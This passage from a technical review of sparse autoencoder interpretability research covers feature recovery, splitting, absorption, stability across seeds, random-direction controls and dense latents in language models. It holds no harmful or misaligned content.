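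To train the sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues recorded the activations of the layer's 512 neurons on 40 million passages and used 8 billion of the resulting vectors. The autoencoders ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, or 1 to 256 times the number of neurons. Some latents stopped responding to any input during training, so at four points the researchers reset these dead latents to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

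The main dictionary had 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million test tokens, and another 292 activated on less than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. The researchers left both groups out of their analysis.

### The latent for Arabic script

One latent responds to text in Arabic script, including Persian and Urdu. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent. The latent is more specific at higher activations, with Arabic script making up 25% of tokens when it is barely active and 98% when its activation exceeds 5.

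The latent also misses some Arabic text. For example, it is often inactive on the prefix "al-", where a second latent for Arabic script is active instead. Across 40 million tokens, the first latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic score for Arabic script.

Bricken and colleagues then changed the latent's activation to test its effect on the output. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Across the latents they examined, holding one at a high value made the model generate text that fitted its description. This is stronger evidence than the matching inputs, because the sparse autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct activations, without information about the model's predictions.

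No single neuron responds to Arabic script as specifically as this latent does. The latent's direction has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic script as a small part, so someone inspecting the neurons one at a time would probably have missed the feature.

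A sparse autoencoder trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random seed, contained a latent that had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic latent. Across all the latents analysed, the median correlation with the closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic latent and three others for close study because simple rules can identify their inputs, so these four do not show how good a typical latent is.

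### Ratings and recovered loss

To compare latents and neurons more broadly, one of the researchers rated a random selection of both without knowing which were which. He formed a hypothesis about each one and scored it out of 14, based on how confident and specific the hypothesis was and how well it fitted the inputs and the predicted tokens. The examples covered the full range of activations, because the strongest ones alone can make a neuron that responds to several things look specific.

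The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater could not form a hypothesis at all. The gap is large, but it rests on one rater's judgement of 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons. In an automated test, Anthropic's language model Claude used written explanations to judge which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for latents and 53% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

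Interpretable latents could still leave out most of what the layer does. To measure this, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstructions and let the model continue. If L is the model's normal loss, L₀ its loss with all 512 activations set to zero, and L′ its loss with the reconstructions, the share of the layer's benefit that the reconstructions preserve is

(L₀ − L′)/(L₀ − L).

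When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the neuron layer's activations, they preserved 79% of the layer's reduction in loss with a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5% with one of 131,072. These percentages make the reconstructions look better than they are, because a model that has suddenly lost its whole neuron layer is a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues report that a transformer trained from scratch with a small neuron layer can reach similar percentages. The measure also counts every latent, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

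### Feature splitting

Some latents in a small dictionary correspond to several more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Their example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three latents in the middle dictionary, one responds mainly to letters and another to single digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token. Its tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit should not begin with a digit. The third latent puzzled the researchers until they decoded the examples that activated it most strongly and found ordinary text written in base64. The sparse autoencoder learned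 these distinctions without supervision.

Splitting can produce many narrow latents. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "remainder", while a narrower one for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Latents can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the splits don't form a neat tree.

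Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has many similar features, clustered in nearly parallel directions, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. They point out that separate features for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics could be useful to the model, because it could not predict the nouns that follow "the" in physics as sharply by simply adding the effects of "the" and "physics".

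The sparsity penalty is another possible explanation. Suppose "the" and "physics" are features with perpendicular directions, and both are active with value 1. Two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct them, while a single latent pointing halfway between them needs only √2, or about 1.41. With TopK, the combined latent also uses only one of the k places, while separate latents use two. A sparse autoencoder can therefore favour a latent for "the in physics" even if the model represents the two properties separately.

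The loss can favour splitting even when no finer features exist. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data made of two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and penalty than the best dictionary with two latents. The extra latents only described random variation within the clusters.

A sparse autoencoder gives no clear count of a layer's features. In the one-layer model, larger dictionaries kept finding additional, rarer latents. Conjecture had hoped that dead latents would show when a dictionary was too large, because in its artificial data they almost never appeared until latents outnumbered features. With real activations, the number of dead latents also depended on the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training. Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be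 no correct number of features, because some may form continuous families that a dictionary can divide ever more finely.

### Assumptions built in and assumptions tested

Like the toy model, a sparse autoencoder represents activations as a sum of directions, each scaled by one number, with few active at a time. It would describe any layer this way, even one that worked differently, so the one-layer study could not directly test whether features are linear, one-dimensional or sparse. Features that are two-dimensional or active on most inputs would not fit this form, but the autoencoder could still split them among several latents or fail to reconstruct part of them.

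The choice of a one-layer model also makes features more likely to be directions, because the layer's neurons affect the output almost linearly. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their results might therefore carry over less well to deeper models, though other researchers had already found interpretable latents in some of them.

The experiment tested whether directions found from activations alone would respond to recognisable properties, change the output in matching ways and reappear in a second model. For many latents, they did. This supports a decomposition into directions as a useful description of the layer, but it does not prove superposition. Finding thousands of latents in a layer of 512 neurons does not show that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, because the encoder calculates every latent from the hidden code, which makes the latents recoverable by construction.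 Their number is evidence about the packing degree only if they correspond to separate features of the model, which splitting puts in doubt.

Related latents in the one-layer transformer had similar directions, contrary to expectations from the toy model, in which the directions of independent features spread apart. Bricken and colleagues suspect the similarity arises mainly because related features have similar effects on the output, a factor the toy model left out.

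### Larger models and newer variants

Scaling the method up was largely an engineering problem. Bricken and colleagues calculated that, for a layer of 10,000 neurons, a sparse autoencoder with 100 times as many latents would have about 20 billion parameters. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers in 2024 trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and another on Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, only about 12 million of which were ever active. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, using over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. According to the project's paper, many latents probably overlap, so 30 million latents would not mean 30 million features.

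Dead latents became a bigger problem at this scale. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in the largest TopK autoencoders were dead. The GPT-4 team reduced this to 7%, partly by training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed.

Newer variants mostly change how the encoder selects the active latents. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets its weighted sum to zero unless the sum exceeds that threshold. Sums above the threshold stay unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary without an L1 penalty shrinking their values. BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses throughout, applies the TopK rule to a whole batch. For example, with k = 1 and two inputs whose weighted sums are (2, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 0), it keeps the 5 and the 2, both from the first input. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across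 the batch, so an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs.

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders arrange their latents in nested sets and are trained so that the smallest set can give a rough reconstruction on its own. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses one with five sets, in which the early latents capture general information and the later ones add detail. Nesting counteracts absorption, in which a general latent is inactive wherever a more specific one activates in its place. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not respond to "short". Shi and colleagues cite a test on first letters in which nesting reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, while the explained variance fell by two percentage points. Because the training method imposes the hierarchy, finding one in the latents is not evidence that the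 model has it.

All these designs remain in use. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the original ReLU version with BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK on three language models, using 16,384 or 65,536 latents and usually 500 million activation vectors. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines the Gemma Scope 2 collection, which combines JumpReLU with nested sets. The collection's dictionaries for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters have up to 262,000 latents.

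## Tests of whether recovered features belong to the network

Sparse autoencoders can find latents with plausible explanations even in transformers with random, untrained weights, according to a study by Heap and colleagues cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). A latent that people can describe may therefore reflect the text or the method rather than something the network learned.

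### Decoding, identification, replacement and use

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. Four of them cover most of what researchers say about sparse autoencoders.

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Decoding | A given type of readout recovers the feature's value from the activations |
| Identification | The dictionary contains the feature's own direction |
| Replacement | The network behaves the same when reconstructions take the place of its activations |
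| Use | Changing the feature changes the network's behaviour through the claimed route |

The claim that a network has a direction for a feature and the claim that it uses that feature need separate evidence. A linear probe can decode "red" from a local code that has no direction for red, and it can also decode a property that the network's later layers don't use.

### Exact reconstruction from the wrong directions

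Suppose a layer with two units represents four features along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no two are active together. A dictionary with these four directions reconstructs every activation vector exactly, and so does the same dictionary rotated by 45 degrees. For the vector (1, 0), the rotated dictionary has two active latents, which contribute (½, ½) and (½, −½). Each rotated latent responds to two features, but replacing the activations with the reconstruction doesn't change the network's behaviour because the reconstruction is exact.

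The two dictionaries differ only in sparsity. The original needs one latent with an activation of 1, while the rotated one needs two latents whose activations sum to 1.41. An L1 penalty or a TopK rule with k = 1 would favour the original.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, examine when a low reconstruction error is enough to recover the features. Their autoencoder has tied weights and no biases or L1 penalty. They prove that the true directions minimise the error under three conditions: almost every non-empty input has a single active feature, no two directions have a positive inner product, and there are at least as many latents as features. They also state that this solution is unique up to reordering when there are exactly as many latents as features. With a plain ReLU, this cannot be right as stated, because the rotated dictionary meets all the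 conditions and also has zero error. Uniqueness needs a further constraint, such as TopK with k = 1.

The condition on inner products is restrictive, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy it. Cui and colleagues' simulation exceeds this limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, each latent responded to fewer of them, which agrees with the trend in the theorem but does not test the theorem.

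Cui and colleagues also show that decoding can fail when several features are active. Take three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The hidden code is (0.5, 0.2). A sparse autoencoder with exactly the right directions returns the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the code perfectly. Identification and replacement therefore succeed, but the decoded values are wrong for the two opposed features. The layer itself has lost this information, because adding the same amount to both opposed features leaves the code unchanged, although Cui and colleagues treat the failure as a limit of sparse autoencoders.

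### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness result that allows many features to be active at once. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K of M feature directions, each scaled by a nonnegative value. The directions must satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, so that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels. The inputs must also vary enough that, for every set of K features, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the inputs that activate only those features.

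A rival dictionary must meet the same condition on cancellation, at its own level of sparsity, and reconstruct every input exactly. The theorem then restricts it in three ways:

- If it has M directions and uses at most K per input, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- It cannot describe every input with fewer than K directions.
- If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K of them for some input.

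A small case with K = 1 and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows where the factor of two comes from. A rival can drop the third direction, but it then needs both of the others to describe an input that the third described alone. The theorem does not exclude rivals with more than M directions.

Richness is the hardest assumption to meet. With 100,000 features and K = 20, there are about 4 × 10⁸¹ possible sets of 20 features, and the inputs would have to cover every one. The assumption fails if some features never occur together or always do. The theorem also assumes that the activations are sparse sums of features. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) cites identifiability theory as partial support for this. According to that theory, networks trained for classification recover the underlying features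 up to a linear mixture, which sparse coding would then have to undo.

Real sparse autoencoders are approximate and probably have far fewer latents than the network has features. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle, which is that a dictionary of n latents whose error is within a constant factor of the minimum recovers every feature that is frequent enough. A feature is frequent enough if its probability of being active exceeds a constant times the summed probabilities of all features beyond the n most frequent. The proof assumes that the sparsity is right and that no feature is always accompanied by another.

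The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most frequent feature has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the guarantee covers on the order of n^(1−1/α) features for a dictionary of n latents. For 131,072 latents, this is about 360 features at α = 2 and about 7 at α = 1.2, up to an unknown constant factor. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than this.

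### Recovery with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested feature recovery on artificial activations made from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each sparse autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some latent.

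When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none, although all three designs explained about 67% of the activations' variance. TopK recovered 99.9%, which shows that the directions could be identified from the data. The task is still close to the limit of sparse recovery, since the compressed-sensing formula k ln(d/k) gives a width of about 101 even without its constant.

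When frequencies varied widely, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. But frequent features account for most of the activations in this distribution, with the top 8% accounting for about 55% and the top 43% for about 99%. The result fits the order of recovery that Peng and colleagues predict and agrees with Conjecture's finding that accurate reconstruction does not show that the features have been correctly identified.

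### What dictionaries of different sizes share

In a real network nobody knows the true directions, so Peng and colleagues tested consequences of their theory. If dictionaries recover the most frequent features first, larger dictionaries should keep the features of smaller ones. For each of two text-embedding models, they compared a dictionary of 4,096 latents with five larger ones, counting two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In one model 73% of the smaller dictionary's latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries, and in the other 69% did. When they matched latents by activation instead of direction, the shares were 60% and 66%.

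If the features belong to the network, dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also share them. Between 26% and 59% of the dictionaries' directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

These results count against the view that sparse autoencoders produce a new, arbitrary set of directions each time. They are weaker evidence that the directions belong to the network, because regularities in the text could also produce them. In a comparison between the two models, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents had activations with a correlation of at least 0.7, but regularities in the text could explain this too. All of these tests used final text embeddings. Peng and colleagues suggest looking next at residual streams, the vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer.

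### Directions held near random values

If the standard scores measure whether a sparse autoencoder has found a network's features, they should drop when its directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. One control fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another let them move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third fixed the encoder weights, which determine what activates each latent. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

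| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single latent as a probe | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

To compute the editing score, the experimenters use a trained mask to select latents and transfer their values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model write a description of each latent and use it to predict which texts would activate the latent. Accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the one kept near its random start.

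Korznikov and colleagues say that the controls match trained autoencoders, but no single control does so on every measure. Fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with three runs per version. With five latents per probe, the trained autoencoder scored 0.849 and the control kept near its random start scored 0.723.

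Directions that stay "near random" can still learn a substantial amount. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder can also learn, and probes use only the latents' activations, which may explain why a fixed random decoder barely affects probing.

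The controls make high scores weaker evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the network's own features. They also make successful editing weaker evidence that the network uses those features, because a mask trained over tens of thousands of latents can find a combination that works even when the individual directions are poor. They do not show that the trained directions are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and say that a design that clearly beat the controls would provide stronger evidence.

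### Training again from another random start

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, changing only the random seed. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

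Latents that reappeared in at most 5% of runs were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%. Automatic explanations of the unstable latents more often described fragments of words. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of these explanations, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, the researchers removed random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable ones four times as large. Judging by their average frequencies, the unstable sets contained about 1.6 times as many activations, but removing them did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Both therefore depend mainly on the stable latents.

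The unstable directions are concentrated in part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of vectors fills. It was 59% to 65% of the layer's width for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also accounted well for the unstable set in another. Different runs may therefore divide the same region along different axes, as the two dictionaries in the four-feature example do. However, some of this overlap is expected by chance, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a vector's squared length on average.

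This variation weakens the claim that a single latent identifies a feature, but a group of latents may still identify a subspace. As a possible remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most stable ones to start a new autoencoder. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Rare features were the least stable, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts. Still, a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so the direction of a recurring latent is not precisely determined. A method can also repeat the same mistake in every run.

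### Latents that miss their own feature

Absorption, as when a latent for words beginning with S misses "short", follows from the algebra of features that imply each other. Suppose the parent feature, "starts with S", has direction a and value s, and the child feature, "short", has direction c and value t. The child is active only when the parent is. The same activation vector can then be written in two ways:

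sa + tc = (s − t)a + t(a + c).

If s and t are both 1, the first version needs two active latents, while the second needs only one, with the combined direction a + c, and leaves the parent's latent inactive. Sparsity therefore favours the second version.

Absorption weakens identification because the child's latent has a mixed direction. It also undermines decoding from the parent's latent, which misses cases a person would expect it to cover, though a readout that combined both latents could still recover the parent feature. It does not weaken replacement, because reconstruction remains exact.

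Peng and colleagues argue that absorption results from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. They tracked the latent for the prefix "a" across dictionaries of increasing size and measured how often it was active on inputs with four longer prefixes.

| Number of latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
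| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, whose directions also contained part of the direction for "a". The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. But Bal reports that Chanin and colleagues, who first described absorption in language models, could not remove it by changing the dictionary's size or sparsity. The two studies used different kinds of model and dictionary. Peng and colleagues' account of the "a" latents is also an illustration, not a systematic test.

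Even the theorem for parent and child features guarantees only that some latent is active on nearly the right inputs. The directions remain ambiguous, because part of the parent's direction can move into or out of the child's without changing when either latent is active.

### Probing for known properties

If latents match a network's features, they should make it easier to detect properties that people care about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues built probes from latents and found little gain over simple baselines. Korznikov and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that sparse autoencoders generalise poorly.

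A probe on a sparse autoencoder's latents can't have more information than a probe on the original activations, because the encoder computes every latent from those activations. The latents can help only by presenting the information in a more convenient form, for example one that takes fewer labelled examples to learn from. If probing doesn't improve, that weakens the claim that sparse autoencoders help with decoding. It is only weak evidence about whether they identify the network's own features, since an ordinary probe with labels may find a correctly identified direction just as easily.

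Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, with two colleagues, defended sparse autoencoders in 2025 by arguing that researchers should use them to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Someone has to name a property before a probe can look for it, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can suggest properties that nobody had thought to label. In their 2026 paper, single latents did become better at detecting known prefixes, places and species as dictionaries grew, with the best average results at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Because this test compared dictionaries with each other, it does not settle how latents compare with ordinary probes.

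### Switching latents off and on

Bal tested decoding and use directly in a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. He trained two TopK autoencoders with 128 latents each, a good one with k = 4 and a worse one with k = 13, and matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction. He presented each feature alone, set its latent to zero and measured how much the feature's output fell compared with the average change in the other outputs. In a second test, he presented inputs without the feature and forced its latent on.

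In the first run of the good autoencoder, switching off a latent typically changed its own feature's output about 169 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs. In the worse autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) were never active when their feature was present, so switching them off did nothing. The abstract describes these 77% as features that had passed a cosine similarity of 0.90, but only about 11% of the worse autoencoder's features, or about two of 22, passed that test. Bal then repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic program. All 22 features passed in the good autoencoder, though two of their latents were never active. In the worse one, 18 passed and three latents were never active. The increase from about two passing features to 18 suggests that results for the worse autoencoder depend heavily on the run.

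The two inactive matches in the good autoencoder occurred because features 1 and 8 point in opposite directions and Bal's matching ignores signs. Latent 78 was the closest latent to both, with a cosine similarity of −0.9997 to feature 8. It was always active for feature 1 and never for feature 8, because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. But when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs. The latent's direction could therefore be used to control feature 8, even though its activation could not detect the feature.

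This weakens the inference that a latent detects a feature because their directions match. Arguably, though, a latent pointing the opposite way should never have counted as a match. Bal considered only the closest latent for each feature, so another latent might point along feature 8 and detect it properly. Comparing activations as well as directions, as Peng and colleagues did across dictionaries, would reveal such cases.

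Bal also examined a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. He estimated each concept's direction as the difference between the average activations for the two sets and lowered the required similarity to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of their latents was never active on the positive prompts. Switching off the latent for one of these seven concepts typically changed words related to that concept only 1.6 times as much as words related to other concepts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.3. One latent was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may respond to many subjects, or the eight estimated directions may share a component unrelated to the concepts. Cosine similarity alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

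## Features that are active most of the time

The toy model can store extra features with little interference because they are rarely active together, and a sparse autoencoder looks for features by allowing only a few latents to be active at a time. This pattern does not fit properties such as a token's position in its sentence, which every token has and which a language model has to track to predict the full stop. Features that are nonzero on a large share of inputs are called dense.

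### Interference on almost every input

When two on-off features with probabilities p₁ and p₂ share a dimension in opposite directions, the average squared error is 2p₁p₂, compared with p₂(1 − p₂) for dropping the second. Sharing is therefore cheaper only if

p₁ < (1 − p₂)/2.

A very rare feature can share a dimension with one that is active on 30% of inputs, but not with one that is active on 60%. In the 60% case, if the two features are equally important, the network does better by giving the whole dimension to the more common one and dropping the rare one.

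A feature that always has the same value needs no dimension, because a bias can supply it. A bias can also cancel the average interference from a dense feature, but not the variation around that average. An on-off feature that is active half the time has a variance of 0.25, about 25 times that of a feature active on 1% of inputs. At the same overlap, it causes about as much interference as 25 of the rare features. The best arrangement is probably to keep the important dense features at right angles to everything else and pack the sparse ones into the remaining dimensions.

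### Dense latents as a training artefact

Sparse autoencoders trained on language models usually contain some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers long tended to dismiss these latents as noise, partly because the texts that activate them often have nothing obvious in common.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the densest latents in several dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Two latents with clear meanings appeared in every dictionary. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the text, while the other was active on about 35% and was more active near the beginning. The ten densest latents also often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectures that training had failed to find a good solution, so one latent had to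 cancel false activations of the other.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in a 2025 post why the training objective allows dense latents. JumpReLU autoencoders are usually trained with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. One latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to this penalty as 500 latents each active on 0.1% of tokens. Training will keep the dense latent if it lowers reconstruction error more than those 500 would together.

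Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. Up to a constant, a latent active on a share f of tokens then costs

f + f²/f₀,

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term takes over. With f₀ = 0.1, the dense latent in the example costs 3.0, while the 500 rare ones together still cost about 0.5. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed most dense latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

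Dense latents are easy to remove, but they are not necessarily artefacts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that some may represent real directions, and that the penalty may just split them into several rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret. In a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post about this penalty, a reader objects that dense latents might be the axes of a dense subspace. In that case, splitting them would move the dictionary further from the model's features, even if the interpretability scores improved.

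A dense latent can also be a distorted version of a real dense feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 perpendicular features, each active on between 5% and 34.5% of inputs. By the 10% standard, 41 of them are dense. An average of 11 features were active at a time, and a sparse autoencoder that allowed 11 active latents learned all 50 features exactly. When it allowed only five, its latents mixed correlated features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the most distorted. The mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit, so training to reduce error led to the wrong directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most published autoencoders allow too few active latents.

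### Removing the dense subspace and training again

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the activations. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of their analysis used the published Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 JumpReLU latents for each layer's residual stream.

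For the main test, the researchers trained TopK autoencoders on layer 25, the last layer, using a billion tokens. They found the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions, removed each activation vector's component in that subspace, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Very few dense latents formed, whether the new autoencoder had 16,384 or 32,768 latents, though more should have formed if they were a by-product of training. When the researchers instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new autoencoder still had many dense ones. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents either.

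The result links dense latents to a particular part of the activations, but it does not show that this part contains dense features. Dense latents probably account for much more variance than an equal number of sparse ones, so the comparison varies both the kind of latent and the amount of variance removed. Removing a non-dense subspace with the same variance would be a stricter control. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of many sparse features.

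They found the opposed pairs again, and measured them with a score for each latent i:

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j).

If two latents have nearly opposite encoder weights and nearly opposite decoder weights, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Most latents that were active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Denser latents also tended to have higher scores in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

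Such pairs are expected because latents cannot be negative, so a feature that takes both positive and negative values needs two of them. Unlike an opposite pair in the toy model, the two latents may describe a single feature, in which case counting latents overstates the number of dense features. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents in a pair are never active together. Cancellation therefore cannot explain those pairs, because it requires both latents to be active.

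The pairs also depend on the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the outputs of a model's neuron layers instead of reconstructing a hidden code. Six had a plausible interpretation, mostly related to grammar or how the text is divided into tokens, but they did not form opposed pairs. Anthropic was surprised to find interpretable dense latents in a dictionary of 30 million, since feature splitting could have broken them into rarer ones.

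### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six kinds.

| Kind | What it follows | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, whole text in all layers |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
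| Context-binding | The current topic within a particular text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the token scores | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Usually one opposed pair |

At layer 25, nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents 20%. There were 21 alphabet latents, so this layer's dictionary had about 105 dense latents. Since many form pairs, they probably span between 50 and 105 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, or roughly 2% to 5%. Across all layers, Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense latents.

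Nullspace latents can affect a model's predictions without favouring any particular token. The model's final matrix turns the last hidden vector into a score for each token, and these latents lie along directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores. Before this step, the model divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, so a large value along one of these directions shrinks everything else. If this halves the scores of two candidate tokens from 4 and 0 to 2 and 0, the probability of the first falls from 98% to 88%. The model can use such a direction to adjust how confident its predictions are.

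One pair of nullspace latents apparently affects the certainty of the model's predictions through the divisor. The pair's combined activation closely followed the uncertainty of the predictions, and removing the pair's direction made the predictions more certain. This effect was much smaller when the researchers held the divisor fixed, as the explanation predicts. Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on uncertainty.

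Context-binding latents fit the usual idea of a feature less well, because their meaning seems to change from text to text. In one article, one latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another article, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along each latent's direction while it continued a text, then used another language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, 2% to 5% of cases were judged unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The directions may act as temporary slots for whatever the text is about, but the experiment could not rule out that they represent a general property that is hard to name.

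Density seems to depend partly on how finely a dictionary divides a property. Among the alphabet latents, one for tokens beginning with R was active on 16% of tokens, while one for tokens beginning with "br" was active on only 0.6%. Most of the 114 alphabet latents at layer 25 were not dense.

The share of dense latents hardly changed from layer 5 to layer 23, but it rose in the last two layers. The subspace they span changed more. It stayed similar across layers 0 to 4, and a different subspace persisted from about layer 10 to layer 22. The subspace in the last few layers differed from both, as latents that shape the output replaced those that track position and topic.

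### What the reconstruction leaves out

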